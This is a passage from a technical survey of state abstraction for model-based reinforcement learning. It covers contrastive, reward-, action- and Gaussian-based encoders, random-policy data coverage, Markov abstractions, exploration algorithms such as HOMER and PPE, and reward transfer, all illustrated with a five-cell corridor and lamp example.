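Van der Pol and colleagues compared their method with two autoencoders trained for ten times as many passes through the data. In the room with the key, the autoencoder agents needed 13 and 23 steps on the training goals. When the room also contained an envelope, they needed 30 and 60, while the contrastive method still needed under 9. In the garment task, the autoencoder agents needed almost 60. They plausibly did better with the key alone because it is a prominent object in an otherwise simple picture, while most of the detail in a picture of a garment has nothing to do with its position.

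### Telling the next state apart from others

Negatives force the encoder to keep the information that distinguishes the next state from the comparison states. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) interprets the penalty from many negatives as a measure of how crowded the abstract space is around each point when predictions are accurate. Reducing the penalty is therefore approximately equivalent to increasing the entropy of the abstract states, a measure of how widely they are spread.

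The lamp also helps to spread them. Suppose the encoder gives the lamp its own coordinate, with a gap of 1.41 between on and off, and the model predicts that the lamp stays as it is. The lamp switches one time in ten, which adds 0.1 to the average prediction loss. But half of the negatives from the correct next cell now have the wrong lamp state and add nothing to the loss. With J negatives per record, the average loss is 0.1J + 0.1, compared with 0.2J if the encoder drops the lamp. The two losses are equal when J = 1. When J = 3, keeping the lamp lowers the loss from 0.6 to 0.4, and keeping any lamp that switches with a probability below 0.3 would also lower it.

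Efroni and colleagues prove a related result for HOMER, an algorithm that trains a classifier to tell real transitions from fake ones. If the exogenous part of the state never changes, HOMER's criterion separates any two states that differ in it. Their example is an agent walking past a pond, where the classifier can use the ducks to spot the fake transitions. The number of abstract states then grows with the number of ways the ducks can be arranged. In an experiment with 100 slowly changing noise variables, HOMER became much worse at recognising which states were really the same.

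Keeping everything is an advantage if the aim is to recover the full state. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, prove when a contrastive loss does this. Their model has to pick out the true next observation from a set of negatives, and the probability it gives to each candidate depends on the squared distance from its prediction. The theorem makes these assumptions:

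- The true dynamics f are one-to-one and onto, with Gaussian noise added at each step.
- Different states always produce different observations.
- The amount of data goes to infinity and training finds the best possible solution.

The encoding of a state x is then Lx + b, where L is an invertible matrix and b a fixed vector. The learned transition model is

F(z) = L f(L⁻¹(z − b)) + b.

Substituting z = Lx + b gives F(z) = L f(x) + b, which is the encoding of the true next state before noise. So the commuting condition holds, and the encoder merges no states. The matrix L stretches each direction in inverse proportion to its noise, so an exogenous variable that drifts slowly and predictably takes up more of the abstract space than a noisy one.

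The encoder needs the transition model to recover the state accurately. In simulated linear systems, the encodings explained 99% of the variation in the true state when the researchers trained a linear transition model alongside the encoder, but only 74% when they assumed that the state stays the same. The theorem requires one-to-one dynamics, so it does not apply to the corridor, where going right leads to cell 2 from both cell 1 and cell 2.

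### Predicting a reward or another quantity

The encoder can also learn to help predict a chosen quantity, such as the reward. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this added task prevents harmful collapse under ideal conditions. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the encoding of the next observation instead of the observation itself.

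Take a deterministic MDP and any function p of its states. Suppose training has reduced both losses to zero, so that the following equations hold for every state s and action a:

φ(T(s, a)) = F(φ(s), a)

P(φ(s)) = p(s)

Here P is the network that predicts p. By the theorem, any two states that are not bisimilar when p replaces the reward must have different encodings.

To prove it, suppose two states s and u have the same encoding. After any action a, their encodings are F(φ(s), a) and F(φ(u), a), which are also equal. By induction, the encodings stay equal after any sequence of actions. P then gives the same output for both at every step, and since P is always right, p must be equal at every step too. In a deterministic MDP, two states whose values of p agree after every sequence of actions are bisimilar, so states that are not bisimilar cannot have the same encoding.

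In the corridor without the lamp, the extra target needs to carry very little information. Let p be 1 in the end cells and 0 elsewhere. The encoder must then keep all five cells apart, because any two cells differ in p either immediately or after one step. In fact, any p that differs between at least two cells would work, because a consistent model of the corridor must either separate all the cells or merge them all. If the encoder merged cells 1 and 2, going left would force it to merge 0 and 1, then −1 and 0, and finally −2 and −1. Merging any other pair has the same result, since walking right from both cells until the left-hand walk reaches cell 1 puts the other in cell 2. The corridor can't be folded here because F receives the actions under their original names.

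Yu and colleagues tested the theorem on pictures of zero to eight objects, with actions that add or remove an object. The reward was 1 when there were exactly four objects and 0 otherwise. The encoder formed nine clusters, one for each count, when trained on random-policy data with both losses. With only the transition loss, it collapsed to a single cluster, and with only the reward loss, it formed about three coarse groups.

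The theorem leaves several kinds of failure open:

- If p is the same everywhere, all states are bisimilar and total collapse is allowed. Efroni and colleagues point out that this happens whenever an agent has not yet found a reward. In their tests with rare rewards, a method based on bisimulation never solved the task.
- The theorem requires a loss of exactly zero and sets no minimum distance between encodings. With a small remaining loss, different states can be so close together that a planner confuses them. The agent with the reward loss but no negatives failed to find the key, even though the rewards in its room were informative in principle.
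- With limited data, the guarantee covers only differences that the recorded transitions reveal. If the agent tried left in one state and only right in another, the encoder may merge them.
- States that are bisimilar may still get different encodings.

The theorem also does not cover random transitions, so it does not determine whether the encoder keeps the lamp. The transition model outputs a single point, so it cannot predict exactly whether the lamp will switch. If the encodings of "on" and "off" differ by c, the average squared error is at least 0.09c². The lamp does not help to predict the reward, so the encoder that minimizes the losses drops it.

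### Predicting the action

When no rewards are available, the recorded actions can serve as the target. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train a network to predict the action from the encodings of two successive observations. The total loss is

(error in predicting the next encoding) + λ · (error in predicting the action),

where λ is a weight. With a constant encoder, the network can only guess the average action. If we write left as −1 and right as 1, this guess has a squared error of 1 in the corridor. An encoder that keeps all five cells allows perfect prediction, because the agent either moves in the direction of its action or hits a wall that identifies it.

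The researchers first used pictures of coloured dots, with actions that shift the dots by a chosen amount. For a single dot, the encoder output 64 numbers, but nearly all their variation lay in two dimensions, and a grid of dot positions became a nearly square grid in the abstract space. When they set λ to zero, the encoder mapped every position to the same point.

| Picture | Dimensions the agent controls | Significant dimensions in the encoding |
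|---|---|---|
| Two dots, moved separately | 4 | 4 |
| Two dots that move together | 2 | 2 |
| One controlled dot and one moving at random | 2 | 2 |
| Two separate dots, a pair moving together, and one random dot | 6 | 6 |

The encoder left out the random dot's position because it does not help to identify the action, and including it makes the next encoding harder to predict. The encoder would leave out the corridor's lamp for the same reasons.

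Another experiment used images of a triangle that moved and turned. When the agent controlled only the triangle's position, a decoder trained afterwards could draw only a blurred blob in the right place, but when the agent also controlled the rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle with the right orientation. Both cases used the same kind of images, so the difference came from the actions.

In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, planning with this model succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for the Gaussian method described below. The two methods performed about equally on three simpler tasks. However, the best value of λ ranged from 0.1 to 30 across the four tasks, and the best value for one task caused near-total failure in another. Action prediction also only indirectly encourages the encoder to keep information about objects that the agent pushes. In a task with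 a T-shaped block, the encoding captured the agent's position almost perfectly but the block's rotation less accurately. The encoder also cannot represent speeds, because it processes one image at a time.

### Why one step is not enough

An encoder can keep enough information to predict the last action and still give different cells the same code. The following encoder uses three codes for the corridor's five cells.

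| Cell | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A | B | C | A | B |

Going right changes the code from A to B, B to C or C to A, or leaves it at B at the right-hand wall. Going left changes it from B to A, C to B or A to C, or leaves it at A at the left-hand wall. No pair of successive codes can result from both actions, so the network can always identify the action from the two codes. But the encoder assigns the same code to cell 2, which gives a reward, and cell −1, which doesn't.

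Efroni and colleagues identify the cause. One-step action prediction compares only states that can follow the same state, so the loss does not penalize merging two states that have no common predecessor. Cells −1 and 2 are such a pair, as are −2 and 1. The researchers construct a deterministic environment where such a merger ruins exploration, because the agent learns to reach one of the merged states and never looks for the other.

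Also predicting the next code exposes the error in the corridor, because going right from B leads to C from cell −1 but to B from cell 2. As shown above, a consistent model has to separate all five cells or merge them all. Merging them all makes the action unpredictable, so an encoder with both losses at zero must keep the five cells apart.

This does not hold in every environment. In a ring of six cells, an encoder can merge each cell with the one opposite and satisfy both losses perfectly. The three merged pairs form a smaller ring, where left and right still lead to different places. The encoder loses whether the cell's number is odd or even. This changes at every step whatever the agent does, so it is exogenous, but it would matter if a later task placed a reward in only one of two opposite cells.

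### Predicting actions over several steps

Prediction over several steps can separate states that one-step prediction merges. An agent that starts in cell −1 can be in cell −2 after two steps only if it goes left first, and in cell 1 only if it goes right first. If an encoder gives −2 and 1 the same code, the first action becomes unpredictable, so a two-step loss penalises the encoder.

Efroni and colleagues develop this idea into an algorithm called Predictive Path Elimination (PPE). A path is a fixed sequence of actions. For each number of steps, the algorithm tries to keep one path to every state that the agent can reach:

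1. It extends each path from the previous round by every possible action.
2. The agent follows randomly chosen paths from this list and records the final observations.
3. A classifier learns to predict from each final observation which path the agent took.
4. If the classifier gives two paths nearly equal probabilities on every observation, they lead to the same state, and the algorithm deletes one.

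Suppose the agent starts in cell 0. After one step, left and right lead to different cells, so the algorithm keeps both paths. After two steps there are four paths, but left-right and right-left both end in cell 0. The classifier can't tell these two apart from an observation of cell 0, so the algorithm deletes one. The third round extends the three remaining paths to six, which end in four different cells. These include −2 and 1, which the three-code encoder merged.

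The representation leaves out the lamp because the agent chooses its path before it starts and doesn't react to what it sees, so the lamp at the end carries no information about the path. If the agent instead went right whenever the lamp was on, the lamp would help to predict its actions, and the representation could keep it. Ivashkov and colleagues warn of the same problem with recordings from biased policies.

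PPE comes with a guarantee on the amount of data. If S is the largest number of controllable states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode, the number of episodes needed is at most proportional to

S² A² H ln(|𝓕| S A H / δ),

where |𝓕| is the number of classifiers under consideration and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The exogenous variables do not appear directly in this bound, so adding twenty lamps need not increase the amount of data. The guarantee requires the controllable part of the environment to be almost deterministic and to start almost always in the same state. PPE also learns a separate encoder for each step, so it does not recognise cell 1 after one step and cell 1 after three steps as the same place.

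In a combination lock task, the agent must choose the right one of ten actions at every step to earn the main reward, while binary noise variables change slowly in the background. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, but HOMER, one-step action prediction and the bisimulation method failed even at 5 steps. In a grid world with coloured ellipses drifting across the picture, PPE stopped merging different states after 200,000 episodes for each step.

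Ivashkov and colleagues review later work on the approach, including AC-State, which predicts an action from the current observation and one several steps ahead. Among the encoders that predict best, it chooses the one with the fewest codes. AC-State provably recovers the controllable state in finite, deterministic environments if its prediction horizon is long enough and the data cover the environment well. Levine, Stone and Zhang later found cases where it still fails, including some environments with periodic dynamics, and proposed adding a loss for predicting the next abstract state. None of these proofs covers continuous states and actions, so the evidence for one-step prediction in robot tasks is experimental.

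### Spreading the abstract states like a Gaussian

Some methods avoid collapse without adding a prediction target. Some use a fixed vision network, trained on other images, as the encoder. Others predict the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Maes and colleagues object that a fixed encoder limits what the model can represent, and that training against a slow copy does not in general minimise any well-defined loss.

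Their own method, LeWorldModel, requires the abstract states to follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. Checking this directly is difficult in 192 dimensions, the size of its abstract space. Instead, the method picks 1,024 random directions and projects the encodings onto each, which gives a list of single numbers for each direction. The Epps–Pulley test then measures how far each list is from a standard bell curve. The loss is

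(squared error in predicting the next encoding) + 0.1 · (average test result).

The method relies on the fact that a distribution is determined by its projections onto all directions (the Cramér–Wold theorem). If every projection is a standard bell curve, the whole distribution must be the desired Gaussian. A constant encoder gets a large penalty because its outputs all project to the same number in each direction. The method needs no negatives, rewards or decoder, and in practice it has only one weight to tune, compared with six for the closest earlier method.

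A Gaussian target suits some environments better than others. The corridor has only ten states, whose encodings can vary in at most nine dimensions, so an encoder that represents only the state cannot fill 192 dimensions. Encoding any other variation in the picture would bring the encodings closer to the target, whether or not that variation is relevant. Maes and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain why their method did worse than two competing methods in a simple two-room navigation task. Ivashkov and colleagues found that the Gaussian method spread its variation over many dimensions, while action prediction concentrated it in a few. In the two-room task, the Gaussian method's success rate also fell sharply as the goals moved further away, while the success rate of action prediction hardly changed.

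The method has strong guarantees when the world matches its assumption. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) considers worlds whose hidden variables change by a fixed rule with added noise and keep the same overall distribution. It proves that prediction combined with a Gaussian target is guaranteed to recover these variables, up to a linear map, if and only if their distribution is Gaussian. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to environments with actions. Under its conditions, which include enough variation in the actions, training recovers the states and the dynamics up to rotation and reflection. These guarantees cover all the hidden variables, including those the agent cannot control.

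### Which exogenous variables survive

Whether the encoder keeps the lamp's state depends on both the training signal and how the lamp changes. The table compares the corridor's lamp with one that keeps its state for a whole episode and one that takes a new random state at every step. "Optional" means that the loss is the same whether the encoder keeps the lamp's state or drops it.

| Training signal | Switches with probability 0.1 | Fixed for the episode | Random at every step |
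|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction alone | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Prediction and three negatives from the same episode | Kept | Optional | Dropped |
| Prediction and three negatives from any episode | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Prediction and reward | Dropped | Optional | Dropped |
| Prediction and action | Dropped | Optional | Dropped |
| Prediction and Gaussian target | Depends on the weights | Kept | Depends on the weights |

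The reconstruction row holds only if the encoder has enough capacity to represent the lamp, and the Gaussian row holds only if the abstract space has spare dimensions. When the negatives come from the same episode, the encoder doesn't need to represent a fixed lamp, because the lamp's state is the same in all of them and can't help tell them apart.

Whether an encoder keeps an optional variable depends on the network and the course of training. In the counting experiment by Yu and colleagues, the objects' shape and colour stayed the same throughout each episode. The encoder trained on rewards discarded both, and a decoder could not recover them. But the researchers had chosen a very deep network because depth encourages the encoder to merge inputs that differ only in such variables. Even so, the compact clusters sometimes spread out again during training, and the published plots show them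 at their most compact.

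## What a random policy's data covers and what it misses

A training signal can preserve only the differences that appear in the recorded transitions, so the policy that made the recordings matters as much as the loss. Most of the methods described so far used data from a random policy. These data are easy to collect because nobody has to define a reward or train an agent first, and they don't favour any later task. The agent's actions also don't depend on the lamp or anything else it observes, which suits methods that predict actions.

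Another advantage is that the agent tries every action wherever it goes. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure how much the action reveals about the next state once the current state is known. They prove that this quantity, the conditional mutual information, is an upper limit on how much using the action can improve a model's predictions on the same data. In the corridor, left and right always lead to different cells, so the limit equals the entropy of the policy. It is 1 bit for a uniformly random agent, 0.72 bits for one that goes right 80% of the time, and zero for one that always goes right. A model can predict that last agent's data perfectly while ignoring the action. Bateman and colleagues saw this failure in video models trained on expert robot demonstrations. The models tended to predict success whatever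 the commanded action.

### How far a random walk gets

Random actions explore slowly. Number the cells of a longer corridor from 1 to n, and let h_k be the expected number of steps from cell k to the first arrival in cell k + 1. In cell 1, a step to the left hits the wall, so each attempt succeeds with probability one half and h₁ = 2. In any later cell, a step to the left puts the agent in cell k − 1, and it has to return to cell k and try again:

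h_k = 1 + ½(h_{k−1} + h_k), which gives h_k = h_{k−1} + 2 = 2k.

Crossing the whole corridor therefore takes 2 + 4 + … + 2(n − 1) = n(n − 1) steps on average. This is 20 steps for five cells and 9,900 for a hundred, while an agent walking straight would cross the hundred cells in 99 steps.

A random policy covers more ground when its actions are correlated over time. If the agent repeats its previous action 90% of the time, the average for a hundred cells falls to 1,280 steps. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) compares several kinds of random action for collecting navigation data in a simulated maze and finds that "pink" noise, which is correlated over time, covers the maze more effectively. In small environments, even uncorrelated actions can be adequate. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026), a random policy reached about 76%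 of the cells of a U-shaped maze, though this figure counts only the agent's positions, not its speed.

Correlation doesn't help when progress requires a particular sequence of actions. Suppose that one of two actions is right at each of 20 steps, and that a single mistake leads to a dead end. A random agent then reaches the end on average once in 2²⁰ episodes, or about one in a million. Even a million recorded episodes have a 39% chance of containing no successes.

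The data then contain no evidence about what lies at the end. The encoder still produces an output for those observations, but that output doesn't affect the training loss, so the encoder could give the last room the same code as the first. This is why van der Pol and colleagues' theorem requires records of every state-action pair, and why a low loss on random-policy data is little evidence of the model's accuracy in places the random agent never reached.

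A random policy can also cover the whole environment well but collect few examples of the places that matter later. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider note that trained controllers visit a narrower region than the random policy in their evaluation. An optimal agent in the corridor soon spends all its time at one end, while a random one spends only 40% of its time at the two ends together.

### How the policy affects the abstract model

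If the encoder merges states that behave differently, the abstract transition probabilities depend on how the agent acted during recording. For example, if the encoder merges cells 0 and 1 into m, going right from m leads to cell 2 only when the agent is in cell 1. The estimated probability of reaching cell 2 is therefore the share of its time in m that the agent spent in cell 1.

A uniformly random agent spends equal time in all five cells, so the estimate is 0.5. An agent that goes right 80% of the time moves from cell 0 to cell 1 with probability 0.8 and back with probability 0.2. In the long run it must make both crossings equally often, so it must spend four times as long in cell 1 as in cell 0. The estimate becomes 0.8, although the corridor has not changed.

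The difference can change the plan. The table shows the result of value iteration on each estimated model.

| Share of right moves in the data | Estimated chance that right from m leads to cell 2 | Value of m | Best action in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 7.90 | left |
| 50% | 0.5 | 8.18 | right |
| 80% | 0.8 | 8.78 | right |

With data from the agent that mostly went left, the plan is to go left from m. An agent in cell 1 that follows this plan walks to the far end and gets a return of 7.29 instead of 9. Uniformly random data avoid this mistake here only because the corridor is symmetric and the merged cells are on its right side.

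Exact abstractions escape the problem. Whatever the policy, the estimate approaches a weighted average over the states in the group,

Σ w(s) P(z′ | s, a), with the sum over all s for which φ(s) = z,

where the weights w(s) add up to 1. Under the commuting condition, P(z′ | s, a) has the same value F(z′ | z, a) for every state in the group, so the average is F(z′ | z, a) for any weights. The encoder that drops the lamp therefore gives the same model whether the lamp was on for most of the recording or hardly at all. The policy only has to visit each group and try each action there.

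Approximate abstractions limit how much the data-collecting policy can change the estimate. On the floor where moves succeed with probability 0.91 or 0.89 depending on the lamp, every policy gives an estimate between these two numbers, apart from sampling noise.

### Keeping the abstract process Markov

Merging cells 0 and 1 also makes the past informative, because how the agent entered m reveals which cell it is in. Remembering one previous step does not fix this, because the agent can walk back and forth between the two cells without leaving m, and its position still depends on how it entered, however long ago that was. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives a four-state example with the same property. Under a random policy, one action appears to lead from the merged state to a certain neighbour half the time, but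 it always leads there if the agent has just come from that neighbour.

They call an abstraction Markov if the current abstract state gives as much information about the real state as the full history of abstract states and actions. This definition rules out the constant encoder, because its transitions are trivial to predict but its history gives a lot of information about where the agent is. The definition also removes the dependence on the policy, at least among policies that choose actions based only on the abstract state. If the probabilities of the real states within a group are the same for every route into it, they do not change when the agent uses some routes more often.

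Allen and colleagues prove that an abstraction is Markov if two conditions hold at every step, for every policy that acts on the abstract state:

- Inverse model: two successive abstract states give the same probabilities for the action between them as the two real states do.
- Density ratio: P(z′ | z) / P(z′) = P(s′ | z) / P(s′) for every real state s′ in the group z′.

Under the density-ratio condition, knowing the previous abstract state changes the probability of every real state in a group by the same factor, so it does not help tell those states apart.

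The three-code encoder from the discussion of action prediction shows why the inverse model is not enough. It gives cells −2 to 2 the codes A, B, C, A and B, and two successive codes always identify the action. But if the previous code was C, the agent was in cell 0, and under a random policy the probability of code B rises from 0.4 to 0.5, a factor of 1.25. Cells −1 and 2 share this code, but the probability of cell −1 rises from 0.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.5, while that of cell 2 falls to zero. The density-ratio condition therefore fails, and the encoder is not Markov.

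The training objective turns each condition into a loss. The first is the one-step action prediction described earlier. The second trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of successive states from shuffled pairs. An optional third term penalises successive encodings that are too far apart. The objective requires no rewards, decoder or transition model. Random actions help with the first loss. If the agent always took the same action in a given abstract state, that action could be predicted from the state alone, and the encoder would learn nothing from the loss.

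Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier loss is stricter than the theorem requires. It compares individual real states rather than averages over a group of states. Like other contrastive losses, it therefore pushes the encoder to keep information about the corridor's lamp, even though dropping that information satisfies the theorem's conditions.

The first experiment used a six-by-six grid that the agent saw as noisy images. The encoder trained on uniformly random steps without rewards and learned to map each image to two numbers that reproduced the grid's layout. A Q-network trained on these numbers learned as well as one given the true coordinates. However, an encoder trained only to predict actions did equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that the density-ratio loss is necessary. Training with the density-ratio loss alone often failed to converge. In image-based control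 tasks, where training continued on the agent's own experience, adding the objective to a strong model-free method sped up learning in four tasks and slowed it in one.

### Samples that are not independent

Merging states can also undermine guarantees for model-based learning. Most of these guarantees assume that the recorded outcomes of an action are independent, like repeated coin tosses. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that this assumption can fail when an agent collects data through an abstraction.

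In their example, there is one action, and the abstract state A contains two real states. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C otherwise. State 2 leads to B with probability 0.4 and to C otherwise. The agent always returns from B to state 1 and from C to state 2. If it starts in state 1, its first departure from A leads to B with probability 0.6. Its second leads to B with probability

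0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Both outcomes are B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This is higher than the 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 that independent outcomes would give, because a first visit to B returns the agent to the state from which B is more likely.

Starre's dissertation, *Lost in abstraction* (2025), explains why the usual fixes do not work. The standard bound still holds for independent outcomes with different distributions, and for dependent outcomes in an ordinary MDP if they have the same distribution. But outcomes collected through an abstraction can be dependent and also have different distributions.

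The solution is to compare each outcome with the probability that applied to the real state the agent was in, even though the agent doesn't know that state. For the i-th time the agent takes action a in the abstract state, let sᵢ be its real state, and define the error

Zᵢ = (1 if the agent lands in z′, otherwise 0) − P(z′ | sᵢ, a).

Given everything that happened earlier, the expected value of Zᵢ is zero, since the real environment is Markov. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far its sum can drift from zero even if the terms are dependent. After N samples, the estimated distribution is within an L1 distance ε of the average of the true ones, except with probability at most

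δ = 2^K · exp(−Nε²/8),

where K is the number of abstract states.

The bound for dependent samples requires about four times as much data as the corresponding bound for independent samples, because the latter has Nε²/2 in the exponent. For the four-state model that merges cells 0 and 1, an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 4,600 samples of each action in each abstract state, compared with 1,100 if the samples were independent.

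The average in this guarantee still depends on which real states the agent visited, but if the merged states are nearly equivalent, the bounds on lost value hold for any such average. Starre and colleagues use this to extend the guarantee of R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by assuming the highest possible reward for every action it has not yet tried often enough. With a suitable encoder, the number of steps R-MAX needs grows polynomially with the number of abstract states instead of real ones, and how much return it loses depends on the encoder's errors. The theorem assumes that the encoder is given in advance and that the agent keeps returning to every state under any policy, so it does not apply to environments with dead ends.

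### Exploring and abstracting in turns

An agent needs data from the whole environment to learn a good encoder, but it needs a good encoder to recognise which places it has already explored. HOMER, the algorithm introduced in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019), learns the encoder and explores together, one time step at a time.

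In the 20-step lock, an agent that knows how to get through the first nine steps can repeat them and try both actions at the tenth. If it can tell the right path from a dead end, doing this at each step opens the lock in about 40 episodes instead of a million.

HOMER's encoder merges two observations if they are kinematically inseparable, which means that they satisfy two requirements:

- Forward: every action leads to each next observation with the same probability from both.
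- Backward: both give the same probabilities for which observation and action came before, however the agent chose its earlier observations and actions.

The backward requirement is the useful one for exploration. It implies that a policy that is best at reaching one of the two observations is also best at reaching the other, so the agent needs only one policy for the whole group. For each time step h, HOMER then does the following:

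1. The agent follows a randomly chosen exploration policy to step h − 1, takes a random action and records the result.
2. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from fake ones made by swapping the final observations. It sees each observation only as one of N codes, and these codes become the abstract states.
3. For each code, the agent learns a policy that maximises the probability of reaching it at step h. These policies join the collection for the next round.

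Misra and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final collection contains a policy for every state that reaches it at least half as often as the best possible policy would. The proof assumes that each observation can come from only one underlying state, and that the available classifiers and policies include sufficiently good ones. The number of episodes does not depend directly on the number of possible observations, which can be infinite. One term in the bound, however, is proportional to

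N⁸ A⁴ H / p³,

where A is the number of actions, H is the length of an episode and p is the best achievable probability of reaching the hardest state. With N = 5 and A = 2, N⁸A⁴ is already over six million, so the theorem shows that the growth is polynomial but gives no realistic estimate of the data needed.

The experiments used locks with ten actions and up to 100 steps. At 100 steps, random actions earn the main reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Small rewards for mistakes made the locks even harder. Standard model-free agents failed on locks longer than three steps. With a bonus for unfamiliar observations, they solved locks of up to 25 steps, while HOMER solved every length tested.

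The observations in this lock contained fresh noise at every step. HOMER fails on much shorter locks when the noise changes slowly, as in Efroni and colleagues' tests. If a lamp usually keeps its state from one step to the next, "lamp on" and "lamp off" are kinematically separable.

### Using a known symmetry to explore

If the designer already knows an MDP homomorphism, the agent can use it to decide where to collect data. In *Geometric Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, De Santi, Arangath Joseph and colleagues (2024) study an agent that must measure an unknown quantity in every state, such as pollution around a chimney. Their algorithm plans in the abstract MDP, with larger rewards for groups of equivalent states that have few or noisy measurements. It then lifts the policy to the real environment and pools the measurements within each group.

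If the homomorphism reduces the number of states to a fraction Φ of the original, the bound on the number of samples is multiplied by Φ^{3/2}. The pollution experiment had 240 locations, at 30 distances and 8 angles. If pollution depends only on distance, then Φ = 1/8 and the bound is about 23 times lower. In another experiment, the states were strings of up to five chemical elements whose toxicity did not depend on their order, which reduced 363 states to 55. The agent needed fewer samples in both experiments than the same algorithm without the symmetry. However, the theorem assumes that all groups of equivalent states are the same size, and the strings violate this because five copies of one element have only one possible order, while some mixtures have 30.

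The method also assumes known transition probabilities, so it shows how a homomorphism can speed up measurement but not how to explore an environment with unknown dynamics.

### Curiosity instead of chance

Recent work on world models (learned models of how an environment changes) mostly gives the agent an artificial reward for informative experience instead of having it act randomly. A common method is to train several models and reward the agent for going where their predictions disagree. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses this method in simulated driving; purely random exploration would not be practical on real roads. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) finds that data collected this way cover more than data from an agent pursuing a task, and that adding such data helps when the agent later encounters unfamiliar states.

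Bateman and colleagues reward a transition if it makes the agent's action easier to identify than the existing data would suggest, and if it starts from a state with few recordings. In simulated robot manipulation, they added 500 episodes collected this way to 3,000 expert demonstrations. The resulting model predicted the effect of actions on the robot's hand as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

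*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 exploration bonuses, using policies trained inside each world model before the agent had practised the task. Bonuses for prediction error or uncertainty worked best overall. But in Craftax, a game about gathering resources and crafting tools, many bonuses for visiting rare states or learning distinct skills gave no advantage over random exploration. The best method reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task itself.

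*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained language models on recordings of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Later reinforcement learning was substantially less successful when the recordings used random actions instead of the model's own. The random recordings also replaced the model's reasoning with one fixed sentence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage.

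*PlayWorld* (2026) notes that rewarding uncertainty on physical robots requires frequent model updates while the robot is running, and that the changing reward makes the robot's behaviour harder to monitor. Its robots instead use an existing policy to follow a wide range of language instructions. The resulting actions are less evenly distributed than random ones, but the robot handles objects in many ways that random arm movements would rarely produce.

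## Transfer: using the abstract model on new tasks

An agent that explores without a reward can't know what its model will be for. The hope is that one abstract model will serve many downstream tasks, including some that nobody had in mind when the agent was recording. An agent can reuse a model in several ways:

- It can plan in the model with the new task's reward.
- It can learn the new task by trial and error, with the abstract state as input instead of the raw observation.
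- It can keep the transition model and train only a new encoder, if the environment works as before but looks different.

Planning and trial-and-error learning both depend on whether the abstract states contain whatever the new reward depends on.

### When a new reward is safe

The commuting condition does not involve rewards, so an encoder and a transition model that satisfy it still do when the reward changes. For the model to be an exact compression of the new task as well, the new reward R′ must satisfy

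R′(s, a) = R̄′(φ(s), a) for every state s and action a,

where R̄′ is some function of the abstract state and the action. In other words, a new task is safe if its reward depends only on the abstract state and the action. The proof that optimal Q-values agree then applies as before, and the best plan in the small model is also the best plan in the real environment. If the model relabels actions, g_s(a) replaces a on the right-hand side.

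*Learning Abstract Models for Strategic Exploration and Fast Reward Transfer* (Liu, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives essentially this condition and adds that the model must contain every abstract state the new task requires. Whether it does depends on how far the agent explored.

The following table shows the result of applying the reward condition to the corridor's three exact models: the folded one with three states, the one with five cells, and the full MDP with ten states. Each new task gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins in the place described.

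| Where the new task pays | Folded model | Five-cell model | Full MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | works | works | works |
| Cell 2 only | fails | works | works |
| Cell 2 when the lamp is on, cell −2 when it is off | fails | fails | works |

If only the right end gives a reward, the best policy is to walk right from every cell. The values of cells −2 to 2 are then 6.56, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, and the five-cell model gives these values exactly. The folded model merges cells −2 and 2 into one state, although their values are 6.56 and 10. If it uses the average reward of 0.5 for both, its best policy is still "always go outward". An agent that follows this policy from cell −1 walks to the left end and never receives a reward, although walking right would have given it a return of 7.29.

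The transitions are exact and the reward is wrong by 0.5, so the value bound for approximate models limits the error in value to 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The error reaches this bound at both ends, where the folded model gives a value of 5 but the real returns from going outward are 0 on the left and 10 on the right. A smaller mismatch does much less harm. If the left end gave a reward of 0.9 and the right end 1, going outward would still be optimal everywhere except in cell 0, where the agent might pick the wrong direction.

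When the lamp determines which end gives the reward, the five-cell model can only assign each end an average reward of 0.5, so the best plan under that model is to go to the nearer end and stay. An agent that can see the lamp does better by walking to whichever end currently gives the reward.

| Starting point | Stay at the nearer end | Follow the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The end that currently pays | 6.79 | 7.53 |
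| The other end | 3.21 | 4.78 |

The ten states also compress exactly for this task, but to a different set of five. The abstract state is the distance, from 0 to 4, to the end that currently gives the reward, and the actions are "towards" and "away". When the lamp switches, a distance d becomes 4 − d. Each of these tasks therefore has its own small exact model, but of the models considered here, only the full MDP works for all of them.

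### Which abstractions depend on the task

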